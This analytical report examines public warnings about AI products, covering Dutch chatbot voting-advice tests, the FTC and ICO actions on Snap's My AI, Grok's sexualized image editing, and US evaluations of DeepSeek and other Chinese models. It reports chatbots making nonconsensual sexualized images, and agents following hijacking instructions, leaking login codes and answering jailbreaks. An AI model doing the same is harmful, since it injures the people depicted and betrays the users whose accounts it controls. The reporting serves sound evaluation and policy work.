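$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is how much the share typically moves from one wording to another. With 3,000 profiles the second term contributes less than one percentage point. Suppose (with an invented figure) that wording typically moves the share by 8 points. A test with one wording would then have an error of about 8 points however many profiles it used, and a test with ten wordings an error of under 3.

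AP said that the same two parties came up whatever the user's question or command, which suggests that it tried several prompts. Its statement does not say how much the share varied between prompts. An error of 8 points would hardly matter for the October finding, because 56% is so far from 13%, but it would make it hard to tell whether a chatbot had improved from, say, 56% to 50%.

Running each voter profile several times would show whether a chatbot's errors are consistent or random. A chatbot that picks the right party 60% of the time might always be right for 60% of voters and always wrong for the rest, or it might be right six times out of ten for everyone. A test that runs each profile once gives 60% either way. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help a user in the second case, but in the first it would only make a misled voter more confident.

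The comparison with the voting aids was probably also a little unfair to the chatbots. If AP built a typical CDA voter from StemWijzer's questions, StemWijzer was almost bound to recommend the CDA. A fairer comparison would put profiles built from one aid into the other and count how often they disagree. The aids may disagree quite often about neighboring parties, but it's hard to believe they would never recommend the CDA.

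The profiles also represent real users poorly. Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice may mention only rent and immigration, or may already be choosing between two parties. The chatbots might do worse with so little information, or better with only two parties to compare. Testers could find out by asking a few hundred volunteers to type questions in their own words and then fill in StemWijzer.

Unlike a warning about a treadmill, a warning about a chatbot may be out of date within weeks, and outsiders can't easily tell when that happens. AP could deal with this by including the test dates, the model versions and the date of the next test in the warning.

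### Whether the warning matched the evidence

AP's test supports some of its claims better than others. It supports the claim that these four chatbots were unreliable voting aids in the autumn of 2025. Danish researchers later reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots, which tended to favor certain parties when asked whom to vote for (University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026)). So the problem is not limited to the Dutch party system or to AP's profiles.

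AP also said that the shortcomings result from the way AI chatbots work, but it tested only general-purpose products, so it could not show that a chatbot designed for elections would have the same shortcomings. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe two such chatbots. Wahl.Chat, launched before Germany's 2025 election, relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a party hasn't addressed a point. A Dutch chatbot that Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped to develop explains terms using answers that researchers wrote in advance. Michel Schimpf, who launched Wahl.Chat, thinks it was less biased than ordinary chatbots but concedes that a determined user can still push it toward a biased answer.

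Monique Verdier, the AP's vice president, made the largest claim, that biased advice directly affects "the integrity of free and fair elections". Whether it does depends on how many people ask chatbots for voting advice and how many of them follow it, which the test did not measure.

In an October 2025 survey of a standing panel of Dutch households, about one in ten people said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, according to AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms in society. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that the share was 17.2% among people aged 18 to 34, 8.4% among those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% among older people.

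If 10% of voters asked a chatbot and it wrongly recommended one of the two big parties to 31% of them, about 3% of the electorate received bad advice. If one in five of those people followed it, which is an invented figure, about 0.6% of the vote would move, close to one of parliament's 150 seats. The real effect could be several times larger or close to zero. AP was right to worry, but it had no evidence that chatbots had changed the result of an election.

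### The chatbot that AP didn't name

AP gave one combined figure for the four chatbots and one figure for the worst of them, which its statement doesn't identify. If each chatbot handled the same number of profiles, the other three averaged about 48%:

$$\frac{4 \times 56\% - 80\%}{3} = 48\%$$

One chatbot performed much worse than the other three, but voters who were going to use one anyway could not tell which to avoid. The company behind the worst chatbot was not singled out for criticism, and the other three shared the blame for its result. News reports listed all four products, but the statement affected companies much as a general alert does. An OSHA press release, by comparison, named the employer.

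There are some arguments for AP's choice not to print all four results. People might have taken the best score as a recommendation, although 48% is nowhere near good enough. A ranking would also have gone out of date with the next model update. But AP could have printed the results next to its advice not to use any of the chatbots for voting advice. Each company would then have had a score to improve on before the next election.

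### What AP asked people to do

The advice to voters was well chosen in one respect. It was unlikely to push them toward something worse, because a better product was free and already familiar. In a survey for the interior ministry after the March 2026 elections, 44% of eligible voters said they had used or seen an online voting aid such as StemWijzer, and 84% of those found it easy to understand (Carmiggelt and van de Koppel, 2026, *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026*). Young people, who are the most likely to ask a chatbot, were also the heaviest users of voting aids, at 57%.

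The warning could still have done harm if people took it as advice to keep chatbots out of politics altogether. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, told Euronews that chatbots are good at explaining the concepts in a voting aid's questions, which people otherwise tend to answer at random. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterward, though this does not show that they were better informed. Zhu advises people to ask chatbots about parties but not for a recommendation. AP agreed that chatbots can make election information more accessible, but that part of its message was less likely to make headlines.

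The AP asked the companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Van der Burgt compared this to the way chatbots refuse to help someone build an improvised weapon. The comparison is strained, since choosing a party is legal and something people are supposed to do. Users could also easily get around a refusal by listing some opinions and asking which party holds them. But the request was easier to check than a vague call for more care, because anyone could test a company's compliance by asking its chatbot whom to vote for.

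### The March test

For the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, AP tested five chatbots, including Claude, which had not been in the first test. Local parties, many of which exist in only one town, made up less than 1% of the recommendations, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, the company Beeble's blog post about the study.

This fault differs from the one in October, when the chatbots failed to recommend the CDA despite having plenty of text about it. A party that runs in a single town may hardly appear in a chatbot's training data, so the chatbot may have no information about it. Searching the web might help if the party has put its program online, but it would do less to stop chatbots from repeatedly choosing the same two national parties.

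The under-1% figure also needs a benchmark. In October, AP had the same number of profiles for every party, so the benchmark was 13%. For the second test, it would be the share of profiles for which a local party was the best match, which must be well above 1% if AP's profiles represented local parties at all.

Offering voters an alternative to chatbots is harder in local elections, because every town has its own parties and needs its own voting aid. AI makes these aids cheap to build, but in February 2026 local media in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen reported on AI-generated ones that contained errors and recommended parties that weren't running. Most of the coverage concerned the site Keus, which ran on Claude.

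### The minister's answer

On 20 February, Bikker, a member of parliament for the ChristenUnie, asked the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, what he was doing about these sites and what had resulted from AP's first warning. Heerma replied on 13 March (Bikker and Heerma, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2026). Officials had prepared the reply before AP handed over its second report on 12 March, so it covers only the October report.

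Heerma wrote that AP's report was part of the reason he had started talks with companies that offer large language models, while the ministry's briefing simply gave it as the reason. Heerma had told parliament in a letter of 4 March, *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (2026), that the ministry had spoken to Anthropic and OpenAI about their responsibilities and would stay in touch about reliable election information. He mentioned no commitment or product change by either company.

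The ministry had also met Google and TikTok in February. Google confirmed that its search engine would keep directing people to the government's election website, but this concerned search, not Gemini. The letter doesn't mention xAI, which makes Grok, or Mistral, which makes Le Chat, so by this account the ministry had not yet raised the problem with two of the four companies whose chatbots were in the first test.

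The maker of Keus took the site offline, with a note saying it had been an interesting experiment but still had too many defects. By the ministry's account, this happened within about a week of the first news reports. AP had issued its first warning four months earlier and had not yet issued its second. Press coverage of specific mistakes, such as parties that didn't exist, is a much more likely cause than either warning.

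Heerma also said that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that fail to give reliable, transparent and understandable information. The government had traditionally stayed out of voting aids because it has to be neutral in elections, and he was looking into whether that should change. The EU AI Act treats systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the Dutch law to enforce it was still in preparation. The lack of enforcement power probably weakened AP's warning. When Colorado's attorney general warned parents about chatbots, he could add that he would enforce the law, but a provider that ignored AP risked only more bad publicity. AP also hadn't said in its statement which provider did worst.

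Officials also gave voters slightly different advice. AP said not to use chatbots for voting advice, and the association of Dutch municipalities strongly advised against AI voting aids. Heerma said he would draw attention to the limits of AI voting aids, and that a voting aid is only one source of information beside debates, party programs and conversations. In its briefing, the ministry had summarized this as saying that an *AI* voting aid is only one source, which would have made using one sound acceptable as long as people used other sources too, but the final answer left out "AI".

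### What it would take to credit the warning

The companies do not appear to have done what AP asked. Almost five months after AP called on them to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, it could still collect recommendations for its second test. The Danish researchers were also getting them in the spring of 2026. Some companies may have made their chatbots more cautious, with more refusals or a link to StemWijzer, but we can't tell from AP's two headline figures, because 56% and under 1% measure different things in different elections.

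To detect a change, AP would have to give each chatbot the same profiles and wordings before and after a warning, and publish the refusal rate as well as the parties recommended. It should test the app that voters use, because the version that companies offer to software developers may lack the app's built-in instructions and web search.

Even a clear improvement might come from a routine model update. Testers could check by running an equivalent test in a country whose regulator had issued no warning. If refusals rose from 5% to 40% in the Netherlands and from 5% to 35% in Denmark (invented figures), most of the change would look like a general update, and at most about 5 points would look like a response to AP. This method would miss a response to the Dutch warning if the company changed its chatbot everywhere. A dated explanation from the company would help, although a company has reasons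 to claim that it had already planned the change.

The effect on voters should have been easier to measure. The ministry's survey after the March elections had 3,963 respondents, and two surveys of that size could detect a fall in chatbot use from 10% to about 8%. But Carmiggelt and van de Koppel asked about only four sources of information, none of them chatbots. People who had used one may have ticked the box for an online voting aid or no box at all. The survey also left out Gouda and Leiden, two of the three towns in Bikker's question, because they were trying out a new ballot paper.

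Researchers could use the University of Amsterdam's question about intentions as a baseline if they put it to the same panel again before the next national election. They would also need to ask whether people had heard of the warning. If chatbot use fell as much among people who had not heard of it as among those who had, something else probably caused the drop.

The chatbot companies have the best data on the warning's effect. They could count how many Dutch users a day asked for voting advice and how many asked only for an explanation of a party's position. Both kinds of request should become more common as an election approaches, so simply comparing the weeks before and after 21 October would be misleading. But AP discouraged only requests for advice. If these fell relative to requests for explanations from that day on, the warning would be the most likely reason.

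In December 2025 the Dutch competition and consumer authority, ACM, asked the largest online platforms and search engines for their internal evaluations of the October election, and asked them to publish a version. All replied, though some had not yet finished their evaluations, according to Heerma's March letter. A similar request to the chatbot companies would take little effort, and they could answer it without revealing what individual voters had asked.

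## Naming an AI company before the case is decided: Snap's My AI and Grok

The Dutch data protection authority finished testing chatbots before it warned voters about them, and its warning did not name the one that performed worst. Other authorities have named an AI company while still deciding whether it had done anything wrong. In one American case, the authority named the company, the evidence stayed secret, and no lawsuit followed.

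### The FTC's statement about My AI

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat, in 2023. On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department.

In its three-paragraph *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the FTC disclosed that the complaint concerned My AI and "the allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". It had begun investigating while checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement, and concluded it had "reason to believe" that Snap was violating the law or about to. That is the standard for bringing a case, and it is much weaker than a finding that Snap broke the law. The FTC said it doesn't usually announce referrals but that doing so here was in the public interest.

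The regulator withheld the complaint. Its announcement described no harm, conversation or feature of the chatbot, and didn't say what Snap should change. A parent could not tell from it whether to worry about sexual content, advice on drugs or the use of children's data, and was not told what to do.

Three commissioners voted to issue the statement, and the FTC recorded the other two, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as absent. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, called the closed meeting "farcical" and argued that the complaint misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment, but he couldn't explain why because the complaint was secret. According to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department*, Holyoak thought the commission should have been preparing for the new administration,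 which took office four days later.

Snap told PYMNTS that the complaint was "based on inaccuracies", lacked concrete evidence and identified no tangible harm. Readers could not judge either the accusation or Snap's reply. The CPSC's warning about Peloton's treadmill, by contrast, described both the accidents and the company's objections.

Snap's shares fell 5.24% that day. Shanthi M, in *Snap Stock Plunges On FTC Escalating AI Chatbot Complaint To DOJ*, attributed the fall partly to uncertainty about a ban on TikTok, which competes with Snapchat, so the FTC's announcement can't account for all of it.

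### How the case ended

Ferguson soon became the FTC's chairman. In September 2025 Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner who had served under the previous administration, said "we don't know what has happened to that complaint", according to Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story.

Snap reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that the Justice Department had not acted within the period the law allows, so the matter had gone back to the FTC, which had taken no further action. That period is 45 days, so it probably ended in early March 2025, six months before Slaughter's complaint. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026), which runs to the end of June, lists no civil penalty case against Snap. The timeline on the FTC's case page, *United States of America v. Snap, Inc*, contains only the two statements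 from January 2025.

The announcement therefore served neither families nor Snap well. If the complaint was right, teenagers kept using a chatbot that the FTC thought was harming them, and their parents never learned how it was doing so. If it was wrong, Snap has been left with an accusation that it can't rebut in detail and that the FTC has neither pursued nor withdrawn.

Utah has since sued Snap, on 30 June 2025, partly over My AI. According to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted, exposing “reckless” AI rollout*, the state alleges that Snap's senior engineering managers called the launch "reckless" because of insufficient testing. West Virginia sued on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state cites tests in which My AI told a user posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and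 marijuana, and alleges that the chatbot could access a child's location even when the child had hidden it from friends. Neither state has proved its claims, but because they are in writing, Snap can answer them and parents can learn from them.

### The same chatbot in Britain

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also named Snap over My AI before reaching a decision. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, dated 6 October 2023, reported the ICO's provisional finding that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks before launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. The ICO told readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law, and said Snap might have to withdraw My AI in the UK until it had done an adequate assessment.

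Snap replied in writing and in discussions, and by the end of November it had supplied a much better assessment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On 21 May 2024 the ICO closed the case and announced that the new assessment complied with the law. Stephen Almond, the ICO's regulatory risk director, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" in the regulator's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024).

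Unlike the FTC, the ICO described the suspected breach, said how firm its view was, and announced the outcome in the same way as the accusation. Snap responded in less than two months, but the publicity may have had little influence, since the company also risked losing a product in a country where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users. Nobody measured whether the chatbot became safer for children, and a better risk assessment doesn't show that it did.

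### The argument over naming companies under investigation

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, tried to write a general rule for such announcements. In February 2024 it proposed naming firms it was investigating whenever it judged that this was in the public interest. Until then it had named them only in exceptional circumstances. It argued that earlier announcements would bring forward witnesses and whistleblowers, show the public that it was acting, and prompt other firms to look for the same problem in their own businesses.

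Financial firms and Jeremy Hunt, then the finance minister, objected strongly. Their best argument was that the FCA closed well over half of its investigations without taking action. A customer who took an announcement as proof of guilt would usually have been wrong, and a firm could lose clients and funding long before the FCA cleared it. The first version of the plan would have given firms one working day's notice of an announcement.

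In November 2024 the FCA offered firms ten working days' notice instead and promised to give more weight to the harm a firm might suffer. A House of Lords committee still criticized the plan in a February 2025 report, *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*. The FCA dropped the public interest test the next month and kept its old rule of naming firms only in exceptional circumstances. It said it would also confirm investigations that had already become public by another route, warn about suspected unauthorized businesses, and publish more about its investigations without naming the firms.

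The figure for closed cases is a weaker objection to early naming than it looks. A regulator may close a case because the firm fixed the problem, as Snap did in Britain, or because the evidence was too weak for a penalty. The FCA also planned to name only some firms, perhaps those with the strongest cases against them. But it could not show that the cases it chose would be stronger than its average case, and explaining why a case was closed would do little for a firm that had already lost its customers.

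Confirming a leaked investigation is harder to object to, but the public may still not learn what the regulator is investigating. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, after the New York Post reported the investigation. Neither of the television networks that got the confirmation could say what conduct was under investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The confirmation gave the companies no allegation to answer and their users nothing to act on.

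Companies can rarely get a court to intervene. In February 2026 Cliq, a payment processor, sued the FTC over a press release that it said violated its constitutional rights. Cliq dropped the suit in June, before the court had ruled on the press release. Three weeks earlier, a judge in a separate FTC case had held the company in contempt and ordered it to pay $6.5 million.

Regulators have one good reason to name an AI company early. Investigations take years, and chatbots change in months. The FTC made its referral 21 months after Snap had given My AI to all its users, and by then some of what it had investigated may no longer have been true. But this is an argument for publishing specific facts early, because publishing an accusation without details sooner doesn't protect users any better.

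### Grok: a harm that everyone could see

The problem with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was visible to the public. xAI also owned the social network X, where users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025 X made this easier by adding a button for editing any image on the site. Users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and on 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini.

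Several organizations counted the results:

- Reuters watched for ten minutes on 2 January and saw 102 requests to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21.
- The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour.
- The New York Times found that Grok had posted about 312,000 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's picture and 4.4 million in the nine days after it, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.
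- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

The last three counts work out at roughly 6,700, 8,300 and 11,400 an hour. The differences are unsurprising, since the counts used different dates and definitions of a sexualized image. None of them can show how many of the people pictured were real, or how many had consented.

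The authorities and the company then acted in quick succession:

| Date in 2026 | Authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 January | India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. French ministers referred images to prosecutors. Malaysia's regulator announced an investigation. | X warned that it would treat people who prompted illegal images like people who uploaded them. |
| 5–8 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X urgently. The European Commission called the images illegal and "appalling", and ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. | |
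| 9 January | The British government called the company's first restriction insulting to victims. | X limited Grok's image-making in public replies to paying subscribers. |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation. | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation. | X stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users. It also blocked the making of such images in places where they are illegal. |
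| 15–16 January | The Philippines moved to block Grok. California ordered xAI to stop making and distributing the images. | |
| 21 January–1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia restored access. The European Commission opened a formal investigation. | The company promised the three governments new safeguards. |
| 3–17 February | The ICO and Ireland's data protection authority opened investigations. French prosecutors searched X's Paris office. | |

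The New York Times found that the number of images fell sharply once X had limited the feature to subscribers. But the limits restricted Grok's public account more than the chatbot itself. In mid-January nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it privately for sexualized versions, often explaining that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), and in late January with 29 of 43 (67%). With so few requests, the drop could easily be chance.

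### Publicity, blocks and fines

The restriction of 9 January came a day before the first national block, but it is hard to credit to public criticism alone, because X faced legal threats for as long as it faced criticism. India had already set a deadline and threatened X's legal protection for what its users post. The European Commission had ordered X to preserve evidence, and X had reason to take the order seriously because the Commission had fined it €120 million in another case a month earlier. British ministers were openly discussing a ban.

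The second restriction, which was much stricter, came after two blocks and an Ofcom investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. This suggests that formal action had more effect than criticism, but the two restrictions came only five days apart and the criticism was growing too.

The wording of the second restriction is better evidence that X worried more about fines and blocks than about its reputation. X stopped the making of bikini images of real people only "where it's illegal", and a company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the restriction to those countries. Musk also showed little sign of shame. He had answered some of the bikini pictures with laughing emojis, and he accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. Van Erp argues that publicity needs an audience able to hurt the company, and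 much of X's remaining audience was on Musk's side.

The Reuters tests suggest the opposite. Public posts fell while private ones continued, as we would expect if someone wanted to end the embarrassment without removing the ability. But public posts also did the most harm, because they humiliated people in front of their own followers, so someone trying to reduce harm would also stop them first.

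All three countries that blocked Grok restored access after the company gave assurances, so the blocks secured a promise that public statements had not. Repeating the Reuters test in each country could have shown whether the company kept that promise.

The Grok case is little help in judging whether it is fair to name a company before a finding. Grok's pictures were on a public website with Grok's name on them, so regulators who named it revealed nothing new. In the My AI case, by contrast, the public had only the FTC's word.

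### When a warning is an advertisement

Naming a product can do a different kind of harm when the product is meant for abuse. Most public warnings protect a product's users, but a tool that makes fake nude pictures harms the person in the picture. A warning that names the tool tells potential abusers where to find it.

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced a formal warning to a British company without naming it. The company's tools for making fake nudes drew about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and schoolchildren had used them against classmates. eSafety threatened a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, and in November it reported that the company had cut off access from Australia.

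Unlike the Grok case, this one comes close to separating reputational pressure from the threat of a penalty. The public didn't know the company's name, so damage to its reputation can't explain much of its decision to withdraw from Australia, and the threatened penalty probably does. Withdrawing from one country is also a small concession for a company that can keep its customers elsewhere, and determined Australians could still get access by disguising their location.

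Research on books offers some evidence that bad publicity can increase sales. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, by Jonah Berger, Alan Sorensen and Scott Rasmussen, found that a bad review in the New York Times cut sales of books by established authors by about 15% but raised sales of books by unknown authors by about 45%. People remembered the title and forgot the criticism. The percentages don't carry over to regulators' warnings, which are harsher than book reviews and may attract people who want to use the product to hurt someone. But the pattern probably holds, so naming a product does little harm when everyone already knows it, as with Grok, and may do a lot when hardly anyone does.

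An authority can still help victims without publishing the name. It can give the site's address to schools, search engines, payment companies and app stores so they can block it, and tell the public only how to report an image.

### How AI companies respond to bad publicity

The best-known evidence comes from researchers, not regulators. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They named the three companies they had tested, after sending them the results some weeks earlier. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding two companies that the first audit had left out, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* in 2019. The error rates for darker-skinned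 women were:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved and did better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon very likely had the skill to match Microsoft, so attention is a likely explanation. But Amazon and Kairos have no earlier figures, so they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

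Amazon disputed the audit's method after being named. Microsoft eventually went beyond the audit's recommendations, announcing in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. That decision followed four years of wider controversy about face recognition, so the audit was only partly responsible for it.

Interviews with company insiders help explain such responses. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in the summer of 2023 about what had led their employers to spend more on responsible AI, meaning work on problems such as bias. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press. Six said it helped to show their bosses a list of other companies' public failures, and one called this the most effective argument. This is the general deterrence that Johnson found in his study of OSHA press releases.

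One interviewee said that bad press worries companies partly because it attracts lawsuits. Even a weak case can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may be more embarrassing than the original story. Utah's lawsuit against Snap, which quotes engineering managers, shows that this worry is realistic. Publicity and legal risk are therefore not fully separate pressures, even inside the company.

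The interviews have limits. Wang and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and social media, and most worked on the technical side. People whose job is responsible AI may overrate the events that helped them win arguments. The interviewees described what moved their employers, but nobody checked whether the products got better. Several also said that excitement about generative AI had outweighed the concern. One explained that more people now saw the problem, but that the business had gained even more momentum.

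Fear of publicity can also make a company secretive. One interviewee's employer was working on responsible AI but would not talk about it or do anything visible, in case a journalist judged the effort inadequate. Cartwright had a similar worry about regulators that publicize everything. An authority that wants companies to share their safety tests could reduce the problem by promising not to base a named warning on a voluntary disclosure unless users are in danger.

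Later scores of AI companies suggest that a response to publicity can fade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades named developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in late 2025. Part of the rise came from letting companies submit information directly in 2024, and part of the fall came from tougher criteria and a different set of companies. But the scores give no sign that public grading made developers steadily more open, even though it was repeated, unlike a regulator's single warning.

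## US government evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The US government also publishes evaluations of AI models, including a series on Chinese models that began in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produces these reports, which are not binding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

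### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI published its report on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It tested them on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

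The best US model outperformed DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini matched V3.1's results at 35% lower cost on average.

AI agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

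Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gave some of the scores behind these headlines:

| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (V3.1) | 63–67% |
| Agent tried to leak a user's login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Answers in English with misleading party narratives | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
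| Answers in Chinese with misleading party narratives | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

In the second paragraph of its summary of the DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The summary includes no reply from DeepSeek, whereas the CPSC had to print Peloton's objections next to its treadmill warning.

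### Which findings a user could act on

The hijacking result is the most useful one for ordinary people who let an AI agent into their email, files or accounts. They could reasonably decide not to give a DeepSeek agent that access. The result matters much less to people who only ask a chatbot questions, because a chatbot that can't send or open anything can do little with a malicious instruction.

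The 94% figure describes how the model responds to people with bad intentions. Honest users don't face this risk by using DeepSeek themselves, and avoiding it wouldn't protect them from a criminal who uses it. Companies that build products on the model can respond by adding their own filters.

The result on political narratives is useful to anyone who asks DeepSeek about Chinese politics, but the fourfold ratio makes the difference in English sound larger than it was. On a set of politically sensitive questions in English, 5% of V3.1's answers contained such narratives, compared with 2–3% for the US models. People who use DeepSeek in Chinese have more reason to worry.

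The cost comparison can help a business choose a supplier. The findings on which country leads and how fast Chinese models are spreading are mainly useful for trade and security policy, since a user doesn't become less safe when other people download the same model.

NIST's summary said that DeepSeek's shortcomings might put developers, consumers and national security at risk, but unlike Luxembourg's data protection authority, it gave consumers no advice. CAISI also didn't test the product that most consumers used. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and ran them on its own machines. The app raises a different problem. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2025, reported that the app sends users' data to China. The committee was hardly neutral either, but its finding concerned everyone who had installed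 the app.

### How the later reports changed

CAISI returned to the subject several times, and its tone became noticeably calmer:

| Published | Model (company) | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Capability, censorship, adoption | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
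| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Capability, security, safeguards | Similar to a US model from six months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Cybersecurity only, with the UK | Well below the strongest US models |

The Kimi K2 report had no ministerial statement. CAISI called the model the most capable from a Chinese company at the time, and a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry. The report also gave censorship results by language. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. This breakdown is more useful than a single ratio because readers can find the figure for their own language.

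The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro used a new way of combining scores, which CAISI borrowed from exam design. It treats each model as a student with an ability $\theta_i$ and each task as a question with a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models even if they did not all attempt the same tasks. It reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds ($10^{460/400}$). On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

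CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models, while by DeepSeek's own figures, from benchmarks it chose to report, the gap was about two months. CAISI settled on its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. Some of its tests were also private, which makes it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training.

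In a reversal of its earlier cost finding, CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI said it excluded US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. List prices alone did not determine which model was cheaper to use, because DeepSeek charged more for input tokens and less for output tokens.

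CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) qualified its main judgments with "probably" and reported the developer's own claims alongside its results, which partly substitutes for a right of reply. The security results were mixed. None of the public hijacking attacks tested succeeded against GLM-5.2, and it refused most overtly malicious cybersecurity requests. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

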